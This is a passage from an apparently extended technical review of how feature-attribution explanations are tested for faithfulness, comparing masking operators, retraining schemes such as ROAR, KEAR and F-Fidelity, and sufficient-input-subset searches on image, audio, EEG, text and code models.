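They compared AIM against zeros and a version of ROAD's interpolation on three data sets each of images, audio and EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The table shows which explanation method performed best with each operator. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input, and "size" means that the researchers ignored each value's sign.

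| Type of input | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Audio, waveform | gradient, size | integrated gradients, size | integrated gradients, size |
| Audio, spectrogram | SmoothGrad, size | gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, by electrode | SmoothGrad, squared | integrated gradients | integrated gradients |
| EEG, over time | SmoothGrad, squared | gradient × input, size | integrated gradients |
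| EEG, by frequency | gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

In every row, the winner under AIM differed from the winners under the other two operators. Hsieh and colleagues also checked how well the MoRF and LeRF rankings agreed in 48 combinations of data, model and feature type. AIM gave the best agreement in 30 of them, interpolation in ten and zeros in eight. They caution that agreement doesn't prove a test is unbiased, since interpolation can produce consistent rankings by leaving evidence in the input.

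AIM may also favour certain explanations. A small adversarial change to a value raises the classifier's error by roughly the size of the change times the size of the gradient there. This gives rankings by gradient size an advantage, and in four of the six rows the explanation that scored best under AIM was the size or square of a gradient or SmoothGrad map. Hsieh and colleagues read the audio results as a sign that gradient size reflects the model's behaviour better. It does reflect how the model responds to small adversarial changes, but how the model responds when the evidence is absent is a separate question.

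Their other check on the operators uses random rankings. They argue that a random ranking's MoRF and LeRF curves should coincide, and they report that the gap was generally closer to zero with AIM. But the first ten features in a random order are just as random as the last ten, so the curves should coincide on average with any operator. A gap therefore reflects noise more than bias. The check also can't detect the problem in the breast MRI study, where random rankings did as well as real explanations.

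### Filling gaps in a text

Unlike deletion, a placeholder keeps the sentence's length, but it works only if the model has been trained to handle it. BERT was trained on text with masked words, but GPT-2 was not. Replacement text generated by a language model reads naturally but may restore the evidence that was removed. In "dull plot but superb gripping acting", the word "but" signals a contrast with "dull", so a language model will probably replace "superb" with another word of praise.

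Input marginalisation, a method from 2020, uses such infills to compute attributions. BERT proposes replacements for a word, and the method averages the classifier's probability over them, giving each proposal w a weight equal to its probability according to BERT:

average = Σ p(w | the other words) · f(text with w in the gap).

The word's attribution is the difference between the classifier's output for the original text and for this average, measured in log-odds. *Double Trouble* compares this with leave-one-out, which deletes the word, and finds no evidence that the infill helps.

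The original evidence for input marginalisation came from a test that also used BERT to replace words. *Double Trouble* repeats that test and adds one that deletes words. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better.

| Data and test | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, replacing words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Film reviews, deleting words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
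| Sentence pairs, replacing words | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| Sentence pairs, deleting words | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method scores best when the test masks or replaces input the same way the method does. To avoid this bias, the researchers used other tests, including retraining and agreement with human highlights. Overall, input marginalisation did no better than leave-one-out on these tests, and it agreed less with the human highlights on all three data sets.

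One reason is that predictable words get attributions near zero. In the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 given the other words. Nearly all the weight in the average therefore goes to the original sentence, and the difference is close to zero no matter how much the classifier relies on "hot". When the researchers gave the classifier's last layer random weights, the attributions of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero, so they provided no information about the classifier. This is common, because BERT guessed the missing word correctly in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the data set.

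The other reason is that deleting one word did little damage, lowering the classifiers' accuracy by only one to five percentage points. LIME deletes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When the researchers used BERT to fill those gaps, LIME's explanations did slightly but consistently better in tests that retrain the classifier, though they did not match people's judgments any better. Natural replacements may therefore be more useful when a test masks a large part of the text.

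### Beating random words under two operators

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ask whether an explanation picks out better words than chance does, and whether the answer depends on the operator. They keep the top-ranked 20% of a text's tokens and either delete the rest or replace it with passages from other texts in the same data set, leaving out words that directly name a class. Then they measure how much of the prediction survives:

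retention = (score with kept tokens − score of empty text) / (score of full text − score of empty text).

Suppose the full text scores 0.78, an empty text 0.50 and the kept words 0.72. Retention is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. The researchers also measure retention for 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets with lower retention than the explanation's, so an uninformative explanation should have a win rate of about 50%.

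The experiments tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using attention weights and gradients as explanations. The table shows some of the win rates.

| Model and task | Explanation | Deletion | Infill from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
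| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention looks slightly better than gradients if we delete the other words, but far worse if we replace them with infill. On long reviews, by contrast, infill gives the higher win rate for most models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting 80% of a long review damages the input badly, while infill keeps its normal length.

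The 44-point gap is exceptional, since the median gap for attention across the 21 combinations of model and short-text task was 1.7 points. Infill also changes what the test measures, because the inserted passages can contain evidence that the highlighted words have to outweigh, such as "slow" and "familiar" around "gorgeous" and "seductive". An explanation could therefore fail this test even though its words would be enough on their own.

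With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation had win rates below 50%, mostly for gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations "anti-faithful", meaning worse than random. But nine of the 18 were above 45%, and a tie with a random set counts as a loss, which pulls win rates down. Ties might also explain why the win rate of attention for GPT-2 on short film reviews fell from 59.8% with deletion to about 13% with placeholders. If the placeholders made GPT-2 give almost the same output whichever words remained, most comparisons would be ties.

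The researchers also compared the explanations with words that people had highlighted in the sentence pairs. For the three models they checked, the correlation between agreement with those highlights and the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value. So on this task, an explanation's plausibility did not predict its faithfulness as ICE measures it.

### Fading words instead of deleting them

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, partly mask each word by setting some of the numbers in its embedding to zero. For soft comprehensiveness, they set each number to zero with a probability equal to the word's attribution, which must lie between 0 and 1. For soft sufficiency, they keep each number with that probability. A word with an attribution of 0.9 therefore loses about 90% of its embedding in the first test and about 10% in the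 second. The rest of the calculation follows ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with an adjustment for the score of a blank input.

These scores use the whole attribution, so no one has to decide how many words count as highlighted. Zhao and Aletras measured the scores' diagnosticity against random explanations. Soft comprehensiveness reached 53%, compared with 39% for the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency reached 46%, compared with 35%. On news stories, however, soft sufficiency did worse than the ordinary version, with 29% compared with 39%.

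An improvement to 53% is also modest. Chan and colleagues had found a diagnosticity of 74% to 77% for ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency on other data. Part of the difference may arise because Zhao and Aletras count any rise in the class probability as no change, which can create ties.

Another weakness of soft scores is that they depend on the size of the attributions as well as their order. A method that gave every word an attribution of 0.9 would blank out most of the text in one test and keep most of it in the other, so it would do well on both without distinguishing between any two words. A fair comparison would require giving each method the same total amount of masking.

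### Several operators and a random ranking

Since every operator can fail, the simplest safeguard is to use more than one. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) did this when testing its new attribution method for VMamba, an image classifier that reads a picture as several sequences. With pixels replaced by the average colour, the new method scored significantly higher than its main rival, MambaLRP, on both sizes of VMamba tested. With blur, the two methods were equivalent on the larger model, and the new one was no worse on the smaller. The average-colour results alone would have suggested that the new method was clearly better.

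*READ* (2026), on video, likewise reports separate results for replacing regions with the clip's average and for removing their tokens. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fillers. Averaging reduces the influence of any one filler, but it can hide a reversal like the one in ICE, so separate results are more informative. It also helps to choose operators that fail in different ways. Black and grey squares both have sharp edges, so a method that scores best with both may only be good at placing edges where they confuse the network. For a similar reason, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD to the standard deletion and insertion curves to check whether the mask's shape leaks information.

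Comparing a method's score with that of a random ranking shows whether the method's score is meaningful under a given operator. Without this comparison, Gradient Attention Rollout would seem to do about equally well on the breast MRI scans with black patches and with attention masking.

Random rankings can also mislead. Scattered masks can add confusing patterns as well as remove information, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. A heat map usually masks one or two compact areas, while a random ranking produces something like the flatworm's crossword. That pattern may flip decisions quickly, which can make a good explanation look no better than chance. A useful second baseline would be to move the heat map's mask to a different place, which creates similar edges but covers different evidence.

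Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the classifier's outputs instead of changing the filler. Their method, MCal, replaces the class scores z for a masked input with Wz + b. It chooses W and b so that the corrected class for a masked input matches the classifier's original class for the full input as often as possible. With three classes there are only 12 numbers to fit, and the method needs no access to the classifier's internals. Because the effect of masking grows with the masked area, they recommend a separate correction for each amount of masking. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations had better sufficiency scores when they explained the corrected classifier.

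This correction can remove an average bias towards "healthy", but it can't take into account why a particular scan received a low tumour score. If a scan with its tumour blacked out and one with only irrelevant patches blacked out get the same scores, the correction changes both in the same way. It is also fitted to give the answer "tumor" in both cases, because that was the answer for the full scan. The resulting explanation describes the classifier together with its correction, rather than the classifier people use.

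## Does retraining on masked inputs make the test fairer?

A classifier trained only on whole photographs may react oddly to masked ones, whichever filler a test uses. Some researchers therefore change the classifier instead of the filler. The best-known test of this kind is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*:

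1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the masked training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the class. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so the ranking looked good, but with retraining accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were removed.

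ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Masking a random 90% of the pixels reduced this to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images masked this way reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because masked images were unfamiliar to the first network, rather than because information was missing.

The table shows the new networks' accuracy with 90% of the pixels masked. The last column gives the results of a reversed test, which keeps only the top-ranked pixels. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

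| Ranking | Top 90% masked (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detection | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

Three popular methods did worse than random by ROAR's standard. They also did so on photographs of birds and food with 90% of the pixels masked. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random on all three data sets.

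Hooker and colleagues set the reversed test aside because most methods scored similarly on it. But it ranks the methods in nearly the opposite order from ROAR, with the three popular methods ahead of the random baseline and VarGrad last.

### A different model

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations. Suppose every positive review in a data set contains both "superb" and "gripping", and no negative review contains either. A classifier might learn to rely on "superb" alone, and a perfect explanation would highlight only that word. If we mask "superb" throughout the data set and retrain, the new classifier can rely on "gripping" and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the perfect explanation the worst possible score.

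*GANMEX* (2020) makes the same point, describing ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method identifies the dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were unimportant or other pixels contained the same information. Masking different amounts of the image can help tell these cases apart, because accuracy should fall sharply once no remaining pixels contain that information.

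*Local Additive Feature Attribution* nevertheless counts ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, because it controls for the difference between training and test inputs. This addresses the problem of strange inputs, but not the objection about the model.

### Clues in the masks

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the masks themselves. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels are an additional cue. In ROAR, a leak of the kind that Rong and colleagues measured raises the new network's accuracy, which makes the explanation look worse.

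The smoothness of a map also affects the test result. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) masked half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle. Neither mask was based on what a network uses, yet accuracy after retraining was 71.0% with the scattered pixels and 28.2% with the rectangle. Scattered gaps leave a coarse version of the whole bird, while a rectangle can hide most of it.

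Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real attribution methods and some baselines. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on the retraining version of ROAD in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports that smoothing the maps of its proposed method brought their ROAR score level with those of Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations.

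Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. This difference may partly explain the two methods' success.

### The sign problem

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, give another reason why popular methods do poorly. Many methods give negative scores to features that count against the class. ROAR masks the highest-scoring features first, so these features remain, and the retrained network can use them to identify the class.

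For example, masking the two top-ranked words in the film review "dull plot but superb gripping acting" leaves "dull", which counted against the positive verdict. In a negative review, "dull" counts in favour of the verdict, so it is among the first words masked. If this happens throughout the data set, "dull" remains only in positive reviews, and the retrained classifier can learn that "dull" means "positive".

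Cai and colleagues also give a proof that such a leftover feature becomes more informative about the class after masking. The proof relies on an approximation and assumes that the feature is more common than the class, so the increase isn't guaranteed. But a leftover feature can distort the score even if it becomes less informative.

Parts of the object itself can also get negative scores. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the classifier's score for "kite" and 2 to its score for "eagle", and the two scores are otherwise equal. The feature is evidence for "kite", but it lowers the probability of "kite" from 50% to 27%. A method that explains this probability will give the feature a negative score, and ROAR will leave it in the image.

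One remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Hooker and colleagues had already found that squaring the scores, which gives the same ranking, made the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation slightly better than random. That supports the diagnosis, but the small gain suggests that signs were not the only problem.

### Keeping the top features and training one layer

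Cai and colleagues prefer the reverse test, KEAR (keep and retrain), which masks everything except the top-ranked features. A good explanation should then leave the retrained network with high accuracy. Hooker and colleagues had set this test aside. In the extended version (2025) of their paper, Cai and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison was unfair because it mixed methods that keep the sign with methods that discard it, which exaggerated the differences between ROAR scores.

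KEAR still trains a new model, so KAFT-C is designed to stay closer to the original. It masks the same features as KEAR but retrains only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. It uses a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training epochs, which makes it about 100 times faster than KEAR.

The table gives accuracy with 90% of the pixels masked.

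| Data and test | Better | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR | lower | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, KEAR | higher | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, KAFT-C | higher | 32.9% | 59.2% | 74.2% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | lower | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | higher | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
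| CIFAR-10, KAFT-C | higher | 19.1% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 31.6% |

On MNIST, integrated gradients ranks last under ROAR but first under KEAR and KAFT-C. On both data sets, KEAR and KAFT-C rank the methods in the same order, with random last. Cai and colleagues see this as support for their tests, because they expected integrated gradients to do best on theoretical grounds. This reasoning is partly circular, since such a test is meant to check the theory. Integrated gradients may also have an advantage because it starts from the same blank values that the test uses as filler.

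KEAR can be misleading on its own. On CIFAR-10, a new network reached 84.2% accuracy when trained on SmoothGrad's bottom-ranked tenth of the pixels and 83.5% when trained on its top-ranked tenth. Beating random under KEAR therefore doesn't show that SmoothGrad ranked the pixels correctly. The extended version suggests reading the two tests together, and on CIFAR-10 only integrated gradients then passes, with 83.9% for its top tenth and 79.5% for its bottom tenth.

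Leaks through the mask's shape also affect KEAR, but they raise a method's score instead of lowering it, because high accuracy now counts as success. A method that kept a different corner of the image for each class would get a perfect score. KAFT-C makes such leaks harder to exploit because only the final layer can adapt. But the earlier layers were not trained on masked images, so more of the original problem remains. With random masking on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.3% after full retraining and only 19.1% with KAFT-C.

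For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues combined KAFT-C with a test that masks the features with the largest absolute scores first and again retrains only the final layer. They measured the area between the two accuracy curves, which should be large for a good explanation. For integrated gradients, the area was 21.5 on ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on SwinT, a vision transformer. Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of the image raised the area to about 30 on both models.

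They suggest that features may cancel out along the path that integrated gradients follows. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off the line x₁ = x₂. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the network as well as the test.

### Ranking again after every round

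*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) introduced Recursive ROAR for text. The method masks a share of the top-ranked tokens, retrains the model, recomputes the importance of the remaining tokens, and repeats.

Recursive ROAR recomputes the ranking after retraining because words can be redundant. In the data set where "superb" and "gripping" always occur together, the original classifier does not use "gripping", so an accurate ranking may put it near the bottom. Ordinary ROAR masks "superb" and then irrelevant words, while the retrained classifier relies on "gripping". Recursive ROAR explains the retrained classifier, ranks "gripping" first, and masks it next. Accuracy then drops sharply, as it should for a good explanation method.

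Madsen and colleagues tested four importance measures on eight data sets, using RoBERTa and an older kind of network with attention. They concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) reports some of the RoBERTa results. Each score is the area between a measure's accuracy curve and the random curve, as a percentage of the area for an ideal ranking. On short film reviews, integrated gradients scored 33% and the gradient 26%. On bAbI-2, a set of artificial reasoning questions, the gradient scored higher, with 58% against 42% for integrated gradients.

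Recomputing the explanations after each round keeps the rankings up to date, but from the second round on, they describe a model retrained only for the test instead of the original classifier. The test is also slow because each round has to wait for the previous one.

### Training the model for masking in advance

A model needs no retraining for the test if it already learned to handle masked inputs during its original training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, by Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), proposes adding a masked copy of every training text, with the same label. Each copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six data sets. It raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences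 between the replacement operators used in training.

Hase and colleagues disagree with part of the usual case for retraining. They argue that there is no doubt why a given model's confidence fell, because only the input changed. Their own objection to testing without retraining is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, not the arbitrary factors that affect its response to unfamiliar inputs. Training on masked inputs gives the model data from which to learn how to respond to them.

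Explanations often scored worse on models trained on masked inputs. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best explanations the researchers could find had a comprehensiveness of 72.8 points for ordinary models and 47.8 for those trained on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues say that strange inputs can more easily push a model's confidence to an extreme. But masked training may also have changed how many words the models rely on, so part of the drop could reflect a real difference between the models.

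They also searched directly for the words that gave the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness score. Their parallel local search starts from ten random sets of words and makes small changes, keeping only those that improve the score. With the same budget, typically 1,000 runs of the model, it was the only method that consistently beat random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best. LIME, a popular attribution method, lost to random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

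Madsen, Reddy and Chandar vary the amount of masking more widely. During fine-tuning, they mask tokens in half of the texts in each batch, at a random rate between 0% and 100% for each text, and leave the other half intact. On 16 data sets, this did not reduce RoBERTa's accuracy on unmasked texts, although training took up to about twice as many epochs and sometimes failed on artificial reasoning tasks.

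The study also used a statistical test to check whether masked texts were still unlike the model's training data. The test compared the model's internal values on texts masked according to an explanation with its values on randomly masked texts. Ordinary models often failed, while models trained on masked texts passed in almost every case. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs resemble the training data, but earlier retraining studies had not included this check.

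With such a model, Recursive ROAR's procedure works without retraining. The procedure masks the top-ranked tokens, ranks the rest again, and compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy under random masking. Importance measures that mask tokens did best. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar attribute this to the model's familiarity with masking, but these measures also have the usual advantage of being similar to the test.

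Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, adapt an existing model instead. They fine-tune a copy once, on inputs with up to a fixed share β of their parts masked at random. To test an explanation that highlights s of an input's n parts, they mask a random selection of

min(α · s, β · n)

highlighted parts, where α is the share of the highlighted parts that they would otherwise remove. The limit β · n ensures that the test never masks more than the copy encountered in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning doesn't use any explanations, so their mask shapes can't leak the class to the copy, and the same copy can test every method.

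To check the test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to good explanations, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. For Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the correlation between noise and score should have been −1. It was −0.60 for F-Fidelity and 0.99 for ROAR, so ROAR gave noisier maps better scores. The researchers attribute ROAR's result to information leaks and possible training problems. ROAR's bias toward smooth maps is probably not the cause, since adding noise normally makes a map rougher.

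When the test masked the unhighlighted parts instead, ROAR and F-Fidelity both ordered these maps perfectly. On short film reviews, ordinary masking without fine-tuning also ordered the maps correctly, so that step isn't always necessary. Telling a map from a noisier copy of itself is easier than choosing between two real attribution methods.

F-Fidelity can also help estimate how many parts matter. Zheng and colleagues prove that, if the ranking is correct and the parts fall into distinct tiers of importance, the average score rises as the highlighted set grows to include the whole top tier, then falls once the set is large enough. The turning point therefore indicates the size of the most important group, though that group may not be a minimal flip set.

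### What each test needs

| Test | Training | Inputs to explain | What a good score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | a new model for each method and masking level | all training and test inputs | the remaining parts lack information that the masked parts contained |
| Recursive ROAR | a new model in every round | all inputs, again in every round | the method finds what each successive model relies on |
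| KEAR | as for ROAR | as for ROAR | a new model can learn the classes from the kept parts |
| KAFT-C | the final layer, for each method and masking level | a tenth of the training inputs, and the test inputs | the original model's internal features still work on the kept parts |
| F-Fidelity | one fine-tuning for all methods | test inputs | masking the highlighted parts changes a fine-tuned copy's decisions |
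| Masked training | one training, before the model is in use | test inputs | masking the highlighted parts changes this model's output |

ROAR needs the training data and a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 masked versions of their three data sets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. But ROAR can help with questions about the data, such as which parts of a scan contain signs of a disease. It doesn't need the original model's weights unless the attribution method does.

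KAFT-C and F-Fidelity need the weights and some training data, but far less computation. With masked training, later tests take little computation and apply to the model that people actually use, but someone has to choose this method before the model goes into service. A hospital that already uses an ordinary classifier could fine-tune it on masked inputs, but the test results would apply to the hospital's decisions only if it switched to the new version.

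## Does a flip show what the model relied on?

A flip alone doesn't show why a classifier made its original decision. The mask may have hidden evidence the classifier relied on, or triggered a weakness that doesn't affect how it handles ordinary inputs. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) warn that searching for a small set of features whose removal changes the decision can produce adversarial artefacts that are hard to interpret.

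The usual reply is that a classifier may rely on things no person would call evidence, in which case a faithful explanation should look like nonsense. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, add that a method biased towards sensible-looking regions would mislead people about such a classifier. The 2018 study gives the reply some support, because the sentences that people had marked as describing aroma in a collection of beer reviews were often not enough to preserve a network's decision about aroma.

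A strange-looking critical set could therefore show what the model relied on or be an artifact of the test. To find out which, we need evidence beyond the flip, such as whether the same parts matter to other models and whether random changes also flip the decision.

### Questions cut down to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied what remains of an input after its unimportant words are gone. Their procedure, input reduction, has three steps:

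1. Use gradients to estimate how far deleting each word would lower the model's confidence.
2. Delete the word with the lowest estimate.
3. Repeat with the remaining words, and stop before the model's answer changes.

They also used a beam search to find the shortest possible result.

One model answered questions about a paragraph. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

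This was typical. Questions about paragraphs and questions about pictures both shrank to an average of 2.3 words. In a third task, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, the shortened sentence averaged 1.5 words. With the shortened questions, people's scores fell from 81 to 32 on the paragraph task and from 76 to 41 on the picture task.

The model may not have relied on the word "did". It still had the whole paragraph, and "Colorado Springs experiments" may have been its default answer for that paragraph. If so, the leftover word is unimportant, and the result shows that the model hardly needed the question.

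In another example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph gave practice sites for both the Broncos and the Panthers. The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. Deleting it made the question unanswerable, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the model, not in the explanation, since the low ranking correctly indicated that the answer didn't depend on the team's name.

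Later deletions are harder to interpret because a word's importance can change abruptly as other words are removed. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one deletion. The last few words left therefore reflect how the model handles a fragment, which may differ from how it handled the full question.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs, while still training them on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, but the average length of the reduced questions about paragraphs rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?". Two models can be about equally accurate on ordinary questions and have very different sufficient sets. The extra training may have changed what the models rely on, or only how they respond to fragments.

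However, when the researchers gave 150 reduced sentence pairs to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, so the fragments weren't just quirks of one network. This is probably because the second sentences in the data set contain clues on their own. Other researchers had already used these clues to train models without the first sentence.

These were recurrent networks, an older design that transformers have largely replaced. But transformers can behave similarly. For example, one of Crothers and colleagues' classifiers rated the single word "words" 95% positive.

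### Confident on a twentieth of the pixels

Carter and colleagues introduced sufficient input subsets (SIS), which apply a similar idea to any kind of input. For an image, the search repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the class probability least, until every pixel is masked. It then restores them in reverse order until the probability reaches a threshold, such as 99%.

The resulting set is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single pixel takes the probability below the threshold. Removing the last pixel restored lowers the probability least, and even that takes it below the threshold.

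In the 2020 study, Carter and colleagues ran the search on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the average pixel value as filler. For images the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, fewer than 5% of the pixels (about 50 of 1,024) were enough on average to maintain that confidence. On ImageNet, a faster version of the search found that Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the image for 90% confidence. These pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table in a photograph of a pizza, and they were in the sky in one of a traffic light.

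Four people tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images from the top-ranked 5% of pixels and were right 19.2% of the time. The table shows ResNet18's results.

| Network trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| full images | full images | 95.2% |
| full images | top-ranked 5% | 94.8% |
| full images | random 5% | 10.1% |
| top-ranked 5% | top-ranked 5% | 95.0% |
| random 5% | random 5% | 51.3% |

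Carter and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that the pixel patterns are real signals in the data, since new networks can learn the classes from them. But the choice of pixels can itself reveal the class, which is the same kind of leak that affects ROAR. The search chose pixels based on the original network's confidence in its predicted class, and that prediction was right about 95% of the time. If the search kept blue pixels for aeroplanes and brown ones for deer, a new network could classify the images by colour, even if the full photographs of both contained plenty of blue and brown.

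Other networks trained on full images also classified these pixels poorly. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified just 25.8% of the first one's pixel sets correctly. Carter and colleagues infer that networks can learn many different patterns from the same data. Alternatively, the search may find combinations that one network happens to respond to. Ranking the pixels of a single CIFAR-10 image takes about 525,000 runs of the network, which gives the search many chances to find such a combination. The networks were slightly more confident on the top-ranked 5% of pixels than on the full images.

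Still, the size of the sets is related to how the networks perform on ordinary images. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them and lower confidence would normally make the sets larger. When the researchers randomly dropped a fifth of the pixels during training and testing, the sets grew, and ResNet18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by one point.

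Newer networks differ in how much of an image they need. In the ReX experiments, a vision transformer needed almost six times as many pixels as ConvNeXt to keep its original classification. ReX required only that the class stay the same, not that the network reach a confidence of 90%.

### A code model that flips on newlines

*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) also applies sufficient input subsets to language models that work with program code. Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim (2026), in *Documentation vs. Code Patterns*, instead looked for flips in models that help to write software tests in Java. Each model takes the start of a test, the code it runs and the documentation, and predicts whether the test should expect an exception (an error) or an ordinary result.

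One of these models, TOGLL, has about 110 million parameters and correctly identified 99.98% of the cases that called for an exception. The documentation often states when the code raises an exception. When the researchers deleted those statements, TOGLL's accuracy fell by only 0.09 percentage points.

To find out what the model was using, they ranked the tokens by gradient × input and replaced them one at a time with a generic placeholder. They stopped when the prediction was no longer "exception", or after 30 replacements, and recorded the token that completed the flip. They computed the ranking at both the input embeddings and the sixth layer. The table gives the results for 19,805 correct predictions.

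| | Ranking from input embeddings | Ranking from layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that flipped | 77.4% | 96.9% |
| Median replacements before a flip | 11 | 4 |
| Flips completed by a structural token | 83.3% | 97.8% |
| Flips completed by a newline or tab | 62.2% | 88.5% |
| Flips completed by any other kind of token | 16.7% | 2.2% |

Structural tokens include punctuation, braces, newlines and tabs. The remaining tokens are words, such as "Throwable", but only some of them relate to exceptions. On tests written by human developers, structural tokens still completed 93.6% of the flips.

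The experiment doesn't establish Hossain and colleagues' conclusion that TOGLL relies more on recurring layout patterns than on the meaning of the code, though they may be right. Java code is full of newlines, and the study doesn't report what share of the tokens they make up, or how soon the prediction flips when the tokens to replace are chosen at random. All the flips are also away from "exception". Only about 9% of the cases in the benchmark call for an exception, so TOGLL may fall back on the more common answer whenever its input is badly damaged. A fairer test of layout would be to reformat the code in ways that programmers use and see whether the prediction changes.

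By contrast, Doc2OracLL, a larger model with seven billion parameters, changed its prediction only after the researchers had replaced about 90% of the eligible tokens. Replacing a structural token completed about 23% of these flips. By then almost nothing of the original text was left, so we can learn little about the original decision from the token that completed the flip.

### Optimising the order of removal

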